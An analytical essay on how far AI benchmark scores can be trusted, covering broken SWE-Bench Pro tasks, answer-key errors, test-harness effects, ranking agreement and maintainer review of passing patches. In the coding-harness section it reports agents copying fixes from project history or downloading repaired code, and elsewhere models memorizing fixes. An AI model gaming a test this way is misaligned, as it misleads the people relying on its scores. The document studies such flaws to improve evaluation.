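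The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the benchmark in July 2026, five months after OpenAI had recommended it. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

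In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding software, ran the tests and inspected each project's files several times per task before a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced engineers studied each task and formed an opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

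Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behavior. All of these faults lower scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalog, in which the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

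Low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, inflate scores by passing incomplete work. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Readers therefore cannot tell from an overall figure of 30% broken tasks whether scores are too high or too low.

Separating these tasks from the other broken ones makes it possible to estimate a ceiling for honest scores:

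| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken mainly by low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks | 170 | 180 |
| Ceiling if nobody can pass the others | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The record score of 80.3% is above both ceilings. It corresponds to 587 tasks, at least 26 more than a model could have passed if all the other broken tasks were impossible. Some of those tasks must therefore be passable, perhaps because a model can infer the missing requirement from nearby code, or because it memorized or copied the fix.

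### Tasks that the filter did not flag

Nobody at OpenAI reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. The filter is more likely to miss tests that check too little than tests that are too strict, because good models can pass the lenient tests, leaving fewer failed attempts for the filter to detect.

A random sample avoids this problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Lenient tests were the most common fault. One task is to let people register on NodeBB, a program for running online forums, with an invitation and no email address. The tests supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests instead reject a correct patch.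 Flipt's developers had mistakenly made the rule "is not one of" work like "is one of", and the tests require that behavior.

The post quotes Claude's analysis of individual tasks, which no panel of engineers seems to have checked. The post's examples are more convincing than its counts. A commenter who had audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures without the low-coverage tests are similar, at 23% and 25%.

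Even tests that cover the requested feature can be too lenient and pass patches that are not good enough to use. Project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the audit's findings because it sells coding models that compete on these benchmarks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI published the audit in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check them. Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly. In October 2026, Scale Labs' page on the benchmark still described the benchmark's human checks and did not mention the audit.

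### Wrong answers in question sets

Audits of benchmarks with stored answers most often check the answer key. Wrong answers in the key hide differences between strong models. Suppose model A answers 98% of items correctly and model B answers 94%, so B makes three times as many mistakes. If the key is wrong on a random 5% of the items, A scores about 93% and B about 89%, and B appears to make only about one and a half times as many mistakes.

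The effect is largest when scores are close to the maximum. The leading models now fail so few GSM8K problems that the small share of errors its makers acknowledged in the benchmark could account for most of the failures.

Auditors often look for such errors by finding questions on which most models choose the same answer and it differs from the key. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tried this on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, including the 100 computer-security questions in MMLU. They flagged 1,140 questions, and an automated checker with access to a search engine examined 998 of them. It confirmed an error in the key for 238 (23.8%) and found the key correct for 653.

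An auditor who trusted the majority of models would therefore have replaced a correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The 23.8% is far above the benchmarks' overall error rate because Berriche and colleagues chose questions where models disagreed with the answer key. They found errors in seven of the eight benchmarks, including the MMLU questions. This method misses errors when most models give the same wrong answer as the key.

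Corrections can change what a benchmark measures. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) looked at benchmarks in which a model copies details from a document into labeled fields, and found major errors in the stored answers of every one they examined. Both work at Cleanlab, which develops software for detecting such errors.

The revised version of one financial news dataset corrects some answers, removes ambiguous fields such as a company's sector, and merges two overlapping fields for places. It can be graded more fairly, but it no longer tests some of the harder judgments. A model that scores higher on it may have benefited from the corrections, the easier task or both. Testing the model on the same fields with the old and new answers would separate the two effects.

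### ARC-AGI-3 with two kinds of memory

The same model can get very different scores on a benchmark even when the items and grader are sound. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is, then reach the goal efficiently. People can solve all the games.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% on the ARC Prize foundation's benchmark with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results from the foundation in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

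The setups differ in what information the model carries forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains this for an earlier model, which showed an even larger gap. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores and the total cost of each run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

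| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapted | Cost, standard | Cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The amount of reasoning changed the score by 24 points with the standard setup, but hardly at all with the adapted one. More reasoning also cost less overall, because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

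According to ARC Prize, the adapted test setup adds memory but no information about the games, so the model still has to work out the rules. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore oversimplifies when it credits the score to the harness, the software in a test setup. The standard setup may understate the ability of a model that works best when it can return to its earlier reasoning.

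The adapted score of 99.9% is still a poor basis for comparing OpenAI's models with others. Another lab's model might also gain from a setup designed for it, so comparing its standard score with OpenAI's adapted one would mix the effects of model and setup. The adapted score is relevant to a safety evaluator who wants to know the most that GPT-6 Astra can do. A buyer choosing between models needs results from a common setup, or from the setup in which each would run. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

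The standard setup is also the only one of the two that can still show progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score rose by 7.6 points. The adapted score rose by only 0.1 because it was already close to the maximum.

### Software and limits in coding tests

Coding scores also depend on the test setup. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares results from Terminus-2, which gives every model only a command line, with results from Codex. The last column gives the developers' own figures.

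| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.4 nano by 14 points when both ran with the same simple software. By the developers' figures, nano led by 0.8 points, which is well within the margin of error for 731 tasks. Both comparisons are correct, but the tie is more useful to a company that would run nano in Codex, and the 14-point gap is more useful to one that would connect both models to its own basic tools.

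The software can also give a model access to the answer. CAIS found that agents with a command line could look up the fix in the project's stored history or download the repaired code from the internet. CAIS then hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the fix.

Such copying led the analytics firm Artificial Analysis to replace SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its coding index in June 2026, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 in Codex then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. Because DeepSWE also has different tasks, removing the copied answers may explain only part of the change in ranking.

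Limits on how long a model can work also affect scores. Scale Labs' page lists two scores for GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro, 23.3% in the text and 41.78% in the table. Scale AI ran some models with a cost cap and a 50-turn limit, and others with no cost cap and up to 250 turns. That difference probably explains much of the gap, although the reasoning level may also have differed.

The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% starts from the lower figure. Measured from GPT-5's higher score, the rise is 38.5 points instead of 57, so about a third of the apparent progress could have come from a more generous setup.

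Readers often cannot make such corrections. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that labs publish coding scores with very little information about prompts, tools or software. Some independent evaluators do better. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* includes a dated change log that lists each bug fix and whether it should affect old scores. Epoch AI also blocks internet access and deletes any project history from after the bug report.

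### Setup errors in cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues also examined how the setups of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks affected ten models' scores. Where possible, they changed one setting at a time. To study a scoring rule, for example, they applied two rules to the same saved answers, so any difference in scores came from the rule. Changing the prompt or the length limit required new answers.

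Single settings could determine whether a model appeared to know almost nothing or almost everything:

| Model and benchmark | Setting | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | Stop at the first line break, or let the model finish | 0% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.4, SecEval | Limit answers to 5 tokens, or to 16 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | Match the whole answer, or only its start | 0.3% | 80.0% |
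| Gemma-4, CTI-Bench | Count all answers, or only readable ones | 0.2% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 failed because the service that ran it rejected limits below 16 tokens. Every request produced an error message, and the grader occasionally found the right letter in one. Gemma-4's perfect score came from a CTI-Bench task on which it gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the scoring rule ignored the other 998 questions.

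An attentive evaluator would notice most of these failures, since it is implausible that GPT-5.4 knows nothing about security. Typical effects were much smaller. Changing how the grader finds the answer in a model's text changed scores by a median of 1.3 points among the eight affected models, and changing the prompt style changed them by a median of 7 points among all ten.

Errors that produce a plausible score are harder to catch. On RedSage-Bench, two common scoring methods ranked Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4 in opposite order. When the models wrote out their answers, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and Gemma-4 scored 45.7%. When the evaluators instead compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each option, Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and Gemma-4 scored 86.6%.

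Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models with one standardized setup that kept the original questions and answers. Nine of them moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was between 0.42 and 0.73 on six benchmarks, 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on the MMLU questions, where the new ranking was closer to the reverse of the old one. All four models specialized for cybersecurity fell three to seven places on the MMLU questions.

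With only 100 MMLU questions and ten models, some changes in rank could be due to chance. To check, Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times. Every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so these shifts are unlikely to result from which questions happened to be chosen.

The standardized ranking may not be the true one. It relies on a language model to interpret and grade answers, and it doesn't penalize formatting mistakes that would matter to a company whose software needs answers in a fixed form. But the experiment shows that the original rankings depended heavily on the setup. Readers would have had trouble discovering this, because the benchmarks' documentation did not give enough detail to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings that Berriche and colleagues needed.

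### An audit trail for each score

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes publishing every score with an audit trail. The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed. It would also list the details that the hidden tests require but the task descriptions omit, explain what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and state the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a second score for that part.

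The second score would cover the 418 SWE-bench Verified tasks outside OpenAI's list of faulty ones. If a model with a headline score of 80.9% scored 97% on those tasks, it would have solved nearly everything solvable. If it scored 90%, it would have passed 376 sound tasks and about 28 faulty ones, a sign that it had seen some of the fixes. The headline score would be the same in both cases, and outsiders cannot calculate the second score because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks.

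Labs already disclose some of this. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI put a note about evidence of memorization beside the SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic said in its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its screens flagged some problems as possibly memorized. Ganhotra wants the same standard for internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its own Expert-SWE without describing how it chose or checked the tasks.

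Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers also publish the exact prompts, the model settings, a working copy of the grader and the share of answers it could not read. Evaluators who save the models' raw answers can later correct a scoring rule without running the models again.

Audits mainly require expert time. With five engineers reviewing each task, the 286 flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks require 1,430 reviews. If each took an hour, one full-time engineer would need about nine months. Agents can do much of the reviewing. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. But it identified fewer than half as many tasks with low-coverage tests as the engineers did, so relying on agents alone would leave more of the faults that inflate scores.

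Testing with more than one setup can also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's two best runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $45,000 together, which is often more than a university group can afford.

A cleaned subset has fewer items, so its scores are less precise. Removing the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken would leave 482 tasks and widen the margin of error around a score of 80% from 2.9 points to 3.6. The choice of which tasks to remove can also bias the scores. If auditors check only the tasks that one lab's models fail, the cleaned set will favor that lab. Choosing tasks for review at random, or from the failures of several labs' models, would reduce this bias.

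Publishing the details could also spoil the benchmark. Later models could learn from a list of hidden requirements that the Pylint task needs a function called get_annotation, and then pass without having seen the original fix. Publishers could release the task IDs and verdicts but keep the requirements private. Outsiders could then calculate a second score, but they would have to trust the verdicts or review the tasks themselves.

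## Whether rankings agree from one benchmark to another

The best argument for benchmarks is that they rank models correctly even when the scores are wrong. A benchmark whose scores are off by tens of points may still be useful to a buyer who only needs to know which of two models is better. If benchmarks do rank models correctly, those that test the same ability should put models in nearly the same order, and researchers can check this without knowing any model's true ability.

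### Measuring agreement with five models

Suppose five models take two benchmarks:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Rank | Benchmark 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| B | 85% | 2 | 55% | 1 |
| C | 80% | 3 | 40% | 3 |
| D | 70% | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 30% | 4 |

Every model scores at least 30 points lower on the second benchmark, but the two orders are similar. Five models make ten pairs, and the benchmarks agree on eight of them. They disagree only about A and B and about D and E. Kendall's τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

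τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6

Kendall's τ ranges from −1, when two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders, to 1, when the orders are identical. If no models tie, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so the τ of 0.6 here means they agree on 80% of pairs.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. Four of the n = 5 models differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4:

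ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

The same data can give a Kendall's τ of 0.6 and a Spearman's ρ of 0.8, so a τ from one study is not directly comparable with a ρ from another. Correlations based on only a few models are also unreliable. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a ρ of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time.

Neither measure can detect inflated scores, because a benchmark can shift or compress all the scores without changing the order of the models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *EvalBuilder*, a study of whether language models can build cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks.

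### How well current benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings on about 15 benchmarks, where every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. The median Spearman correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in one category is therefore typically a fair guide to its rank in another.

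These correlations depend partly on which models the comparison includes. Epoch AI warns that the results on one of its benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Suppose five old models and five new ones are tested on two benchmarks. Every new model beats every old one on both, but within each group the two benchmarks' rankings are unrelated. The benchmarks agree on all 25 pairs that contain an old and a new model, and on about 10 of the other 20. Kendall's τ is then about (35 − 10)/45, or 0.56, although comparing the two benchmarks would not help a buyer identify the best new model.

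Another way to measure agreement is to calculate how much of the variation in scores a single number per model can explain. Principal components analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

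In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component accounts for about half the variance in models' benchmark scores. Every benchmark has a positive weight on this component, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using similar models' results, which may have made the pattern look stronger.

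The second component was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and office software but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. A single underlying ability may govern how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Both explanations would produce similar benchmark tables. If there is a single ability, a high rank on existing benchmarks would also predict success on a task that no developer has worked on, but if the abilities are separate, it might not. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities.

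### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory is a set of methods that psychologists developed to compare people who took different tests. Its common two-parameter version, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applies to language models, gives the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item as:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing.

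On an item of difficulty 0, two models with abilities of −1 and 1 have chances of passing of 38% and 62% if a is 0.5, so the result is weak evidence of which model is better. If a is 2, their chances are 12% and 88%. A three-parameter version adds a chance c of guessing correctly, so that P becomes c + (1 − c) times the formula above. With four options and c = 0.25, the weaker model's chance on the item with a = 2 rises from 12% to 34%.

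A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that best fit the record of passes and failures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a similar curve to whole benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper funded by Google DeepMind. The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and the curve uses these to predict the model's score on the benchmark. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

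The index draws on 41 benchmarks and requires at least four results for each model. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and a score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores.

The leading models are close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, of 23 October, put Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

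At this level, the order depends on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate indexes for the two subjects:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

A software company that chose a model by its overall index score would pick the one with the lower software score. Lee's overall score for Fable 5.1 is two points below Mantell and Stewart's. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

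Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, partly to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version's results depend on how perfect scores are treated. A logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. An analyst can avoid this by treating 100% as a slightly lower score, but the capability estimate then depends on the score chosen. With a slope of 1 and no other results, 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

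### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has studied why benchmarks drove progress in AI despite their faults. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. His explanation is that rankings were more stable than scores. Small changes in test data can change a model's accuracy a lot, but in image recognition the order of models usually stayed the same, as it did when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet. Researchers could therefore use the order to tell which of two methods was better.

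Language model rankings agree only moderately from one benchmark to another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 between benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks therefore ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks of the same skill, with an average τ of 0.54 within language understanding and 0.55 within mathematics.

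Zhang and colleagues suspected that the unequal practice Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found caused rankings to disagree, since a model may have practiced much more for one benchmark than for another.

### Giving every model the same practice

Their remedy, train-before-test, needs benchmarks that come with separate practice questions. Zhang and colleagues found 37 with at least 1,000 such questions and kept 24, most of them multiple choice. They then did the following for each benchmark:

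1. They set aside some of the practice questions for validation, unless the benchmark already had a validation set.
2. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of every model on the same remaining questions, up to 50,000 of them, going through the set five times. They repeated this at three learning rates.
3. They kept the version of each model that did best on the validation questions.
4. They tested these versions on the benchmark's test questions and ranked them.

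Fine-tuning produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 models. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so a typical pair of benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average τ between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that had been an outlier, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The average among mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

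After equal practice, a single number per model also captured more of the differences between models. The first principal component of the score table accounted for 86% of the variance, up from 70% before practice. Among the Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%.

The increase in agreement is good evidence that unequal practice causes much of the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues compared the same models on the same benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Their choice of benchmarks may have inflated the increase a little. They dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and these might have shown less agreement.

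Like the adjusted scores of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the new rankings mainly help someone who plans to fine-tune a model. The method is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because some providers do not let customers fine-tune them easily, and to many newer benchmarks, because they have no practice questions.

### Model size as the common factor

The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Larger models do better on almost everything, so part of the agreement between benchmarks may only reflect differences in size. Size cannot explain the rise from 0.52 to 0.76, because the models' sizes stayed the same, but it could explain why one component is so dominant. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's value on this component rises with the computation used to pretrain it.

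Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the common factor in benchmark scores often stands in for model size. Similarly, if children of all ages at a school took the same tests, the older children would do better at both reading and running, and an analyst who ignored age might conclude that one general ability lies behind both.

In Kearns's structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities, plus measurement error, determine its benchmark scores. Factor analysis as psychologists use it does not account for size, because people have no comparable property. An existing method from computer science uses principal components analysis to condense benchmark scores into a few capability estimates and predicts scores on new tasks from those, but it leaves out measurement error.

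Kearns fitted all three to public leaderboard results on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The structured model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis once Kearns took the number of parameters into account, and the dominant factor disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the method from computer science.

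A ranking by the common factor will still usually be right if larger models really are better at most tasks, because the ranking follows size. It is much less useful for choosing between two models of the same size, where any difference must come from something else. Developers rarely publish the sizes of leading commercial models, so outsiders can't easily make the same correction for size.

### Several abilities in one score

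*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a multidimensional version of item response theory, in which each model has several abilities instead of one and each item has a weight for each ability. A word problem about chemistry, for example, might have nonzero weights for both reading and chemistry.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, used this method in *BenchMIRT* (2026) to examine what benchmarks measure. It fitted the method to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to measure reasoning and ten meant to measure safety. The program had no access to these labels, but it found two main abilities that matched them.

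The table shows how strongly scores on some of the benchmarks correlated with each ability. It omits the signs of the correlations because the direction of each ability's scale is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
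| WMDP | Safety | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. One question involves a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what. A model may therefore score low because it is bad at following the story, and a low score is weak evidence about safety in general.

WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model scores higher by not providing it. Models that reasoned better scored lower. Averaging BBQ and WMDP into a single safety score would combine a test that rewards reasoning ability with one that penalizes it.

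Even a single benchmark can contain different kinds of question. HarmBench's requests for phishing emails are much more closely related to safety than its requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

Ai2's results partly support the idea of a common factor, since all six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the same ability, at between 0.67 and 0.97. The disagreement came from adding benchmarks of a different kind, and Ai2 acknowledges that a different selection of benchmarks could produce other abilities. None of the models is newer than March 2025.

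The extra detail helps predict individual answers. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of results on questions it had not seen a model answer, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark. But plain averages were slightly better at ranking models on randomly chosen unseen questions of the same kind.

### Old safety tests and new ones

Mixing different abilities can make a ranking useless. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) compared models' ranks on existing safety tests with their ranks on freshly generated ones. A language model writes each new item by turning a documented incident in which AI caused harm into a harmful request. Automatic checks remove items that are off topic or have unreliable labels. A program then selects items that are hard, varied, unlike existing ones and good at separating models.

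Across 24 models, τ between the average of nine existing safety tests and the new test was −0.016, which means about half of model pairs were in the same order, as expected by chance. Seven of the existing tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two measure whether its output contains harmful language, and models that scored higher on the new test tended to score lower on these two. With only the seven refusal tests, τ was 0.670, which means about 83% of model pairs were in the same order.

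Deniz and colleagues identified the two groups while explaining the poor agreement, so 0.670 may be somewhat too high. The split still makes sense because the new safety test also measures refusal. An average over unlike tests can rank models poorly even if most of the tests rank them reasonably well.

The results for Google's Gemma 3 models show how saturation can hide a difference. On the new requests, the share of safe responses fell from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest, a gap of 8.3 points. On the old tests, the gap was only 1.1 points. The gap in ordinary use is probably smaller than the new test suggests, because the program favored items on which models differ.

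### Saturation and secrecy

When the gaps between models' scores are too small to measure, two benchmarks will rank the models in the same order only by luck. If the five best models all score between 97% and 98%, for example, their order depends mostly on chance. Rankings are therefore likely to agree least on the leading models, which are the ones buyers most often need help choosing between.

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in how fast those with public and private test items saturate. They had expected the public ones to saturate faster. They presented the study at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

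That comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks would be about 7% to 93%. The study gives no evidence that keeping benchmarks private slows saturation, but it can't rule out a large effect.

A benchmark's age and number of items predicted saturation more consistently. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula gives the same gap more weight when there are more items.

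Keeping a benchmark private can stop memorized answers from inflating scores and changing the rankings. But a private benchmark can saturate even if nothing leaks, because models may have learned to do the tasks or developers may have trained them on similar ones. To keep separating the leading models, benchmark makers also have to add harder items or replace the benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to do so.

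### Agreement caused by shared faults

Benchmarks can also agree because they have the same faults. Suppose model A would solve 70% of unseen items and model B would solve 74%, but A has memorized the answers to a random fifth of every public benchmark, which raises its scores to 76%. Ten large benchmarks of this kind will all rank A above B, even though B is better on unseen items.

Combining more benchmarks into an index averages out faults that differ between them but leaves in the faults they share. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, so its combined index, the ECI, may overestimate some models. It cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI would understate how far open models are behind closed ones.

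Researchers can check benchmarks for shared faults by comparing their rankings with those from a different kind of measure. Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They collected Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and posts from question-and-answer sites, all from 2025. Every model in the study was older, so none could have memorized the text.

After equal practice, the benchmark rankings agreed more closely with the perplexity rankings, with the average τ rising from 0.48 to 0.74. That is almost as high as the agreement among the benchmarks themselves. For base models, perplexity before any practice predicted the benchmark rankings after practice even better, with a τ of 0.78. Leaked test questions could not have produced the perplexity rankings, so leaks are unlikely to be the main reason for the agreement.

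Model size could account for much of the match between perplexity and the benchmarks, though, because larger models are better at both predicting text and answering questions.

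## Benchmark scores compared with results in real work

Benchmarks that share a fault can give consistent results that are wrong, so some researchers compare scores with outcomes judged outside the benchmark, such as whether a software maintainer accepts a patch or a client pays for the work. If the outcome is worse than the score suggests, the benchmark may have accepted bad work. The gap could also arise because people used the model badly, the model lacked tools or information, or the outside judge applied a stricter standard than the benchmark was meant to test.

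### Patches that pass the tests and go to a maintainer

The most direct way to compare benchmark scores with real work is to have professionals judge work that has already passed a benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the patches had passed the automated tests. They covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. Nobody told them who had written each patch.

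The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 35 points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote patches the maintainers would merge on about 23%.

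The size of the adjusted gap is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The 68% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's calculation leaves out. The adjusted gap would still be about 16 points at one end of that range and about 30 at the other.

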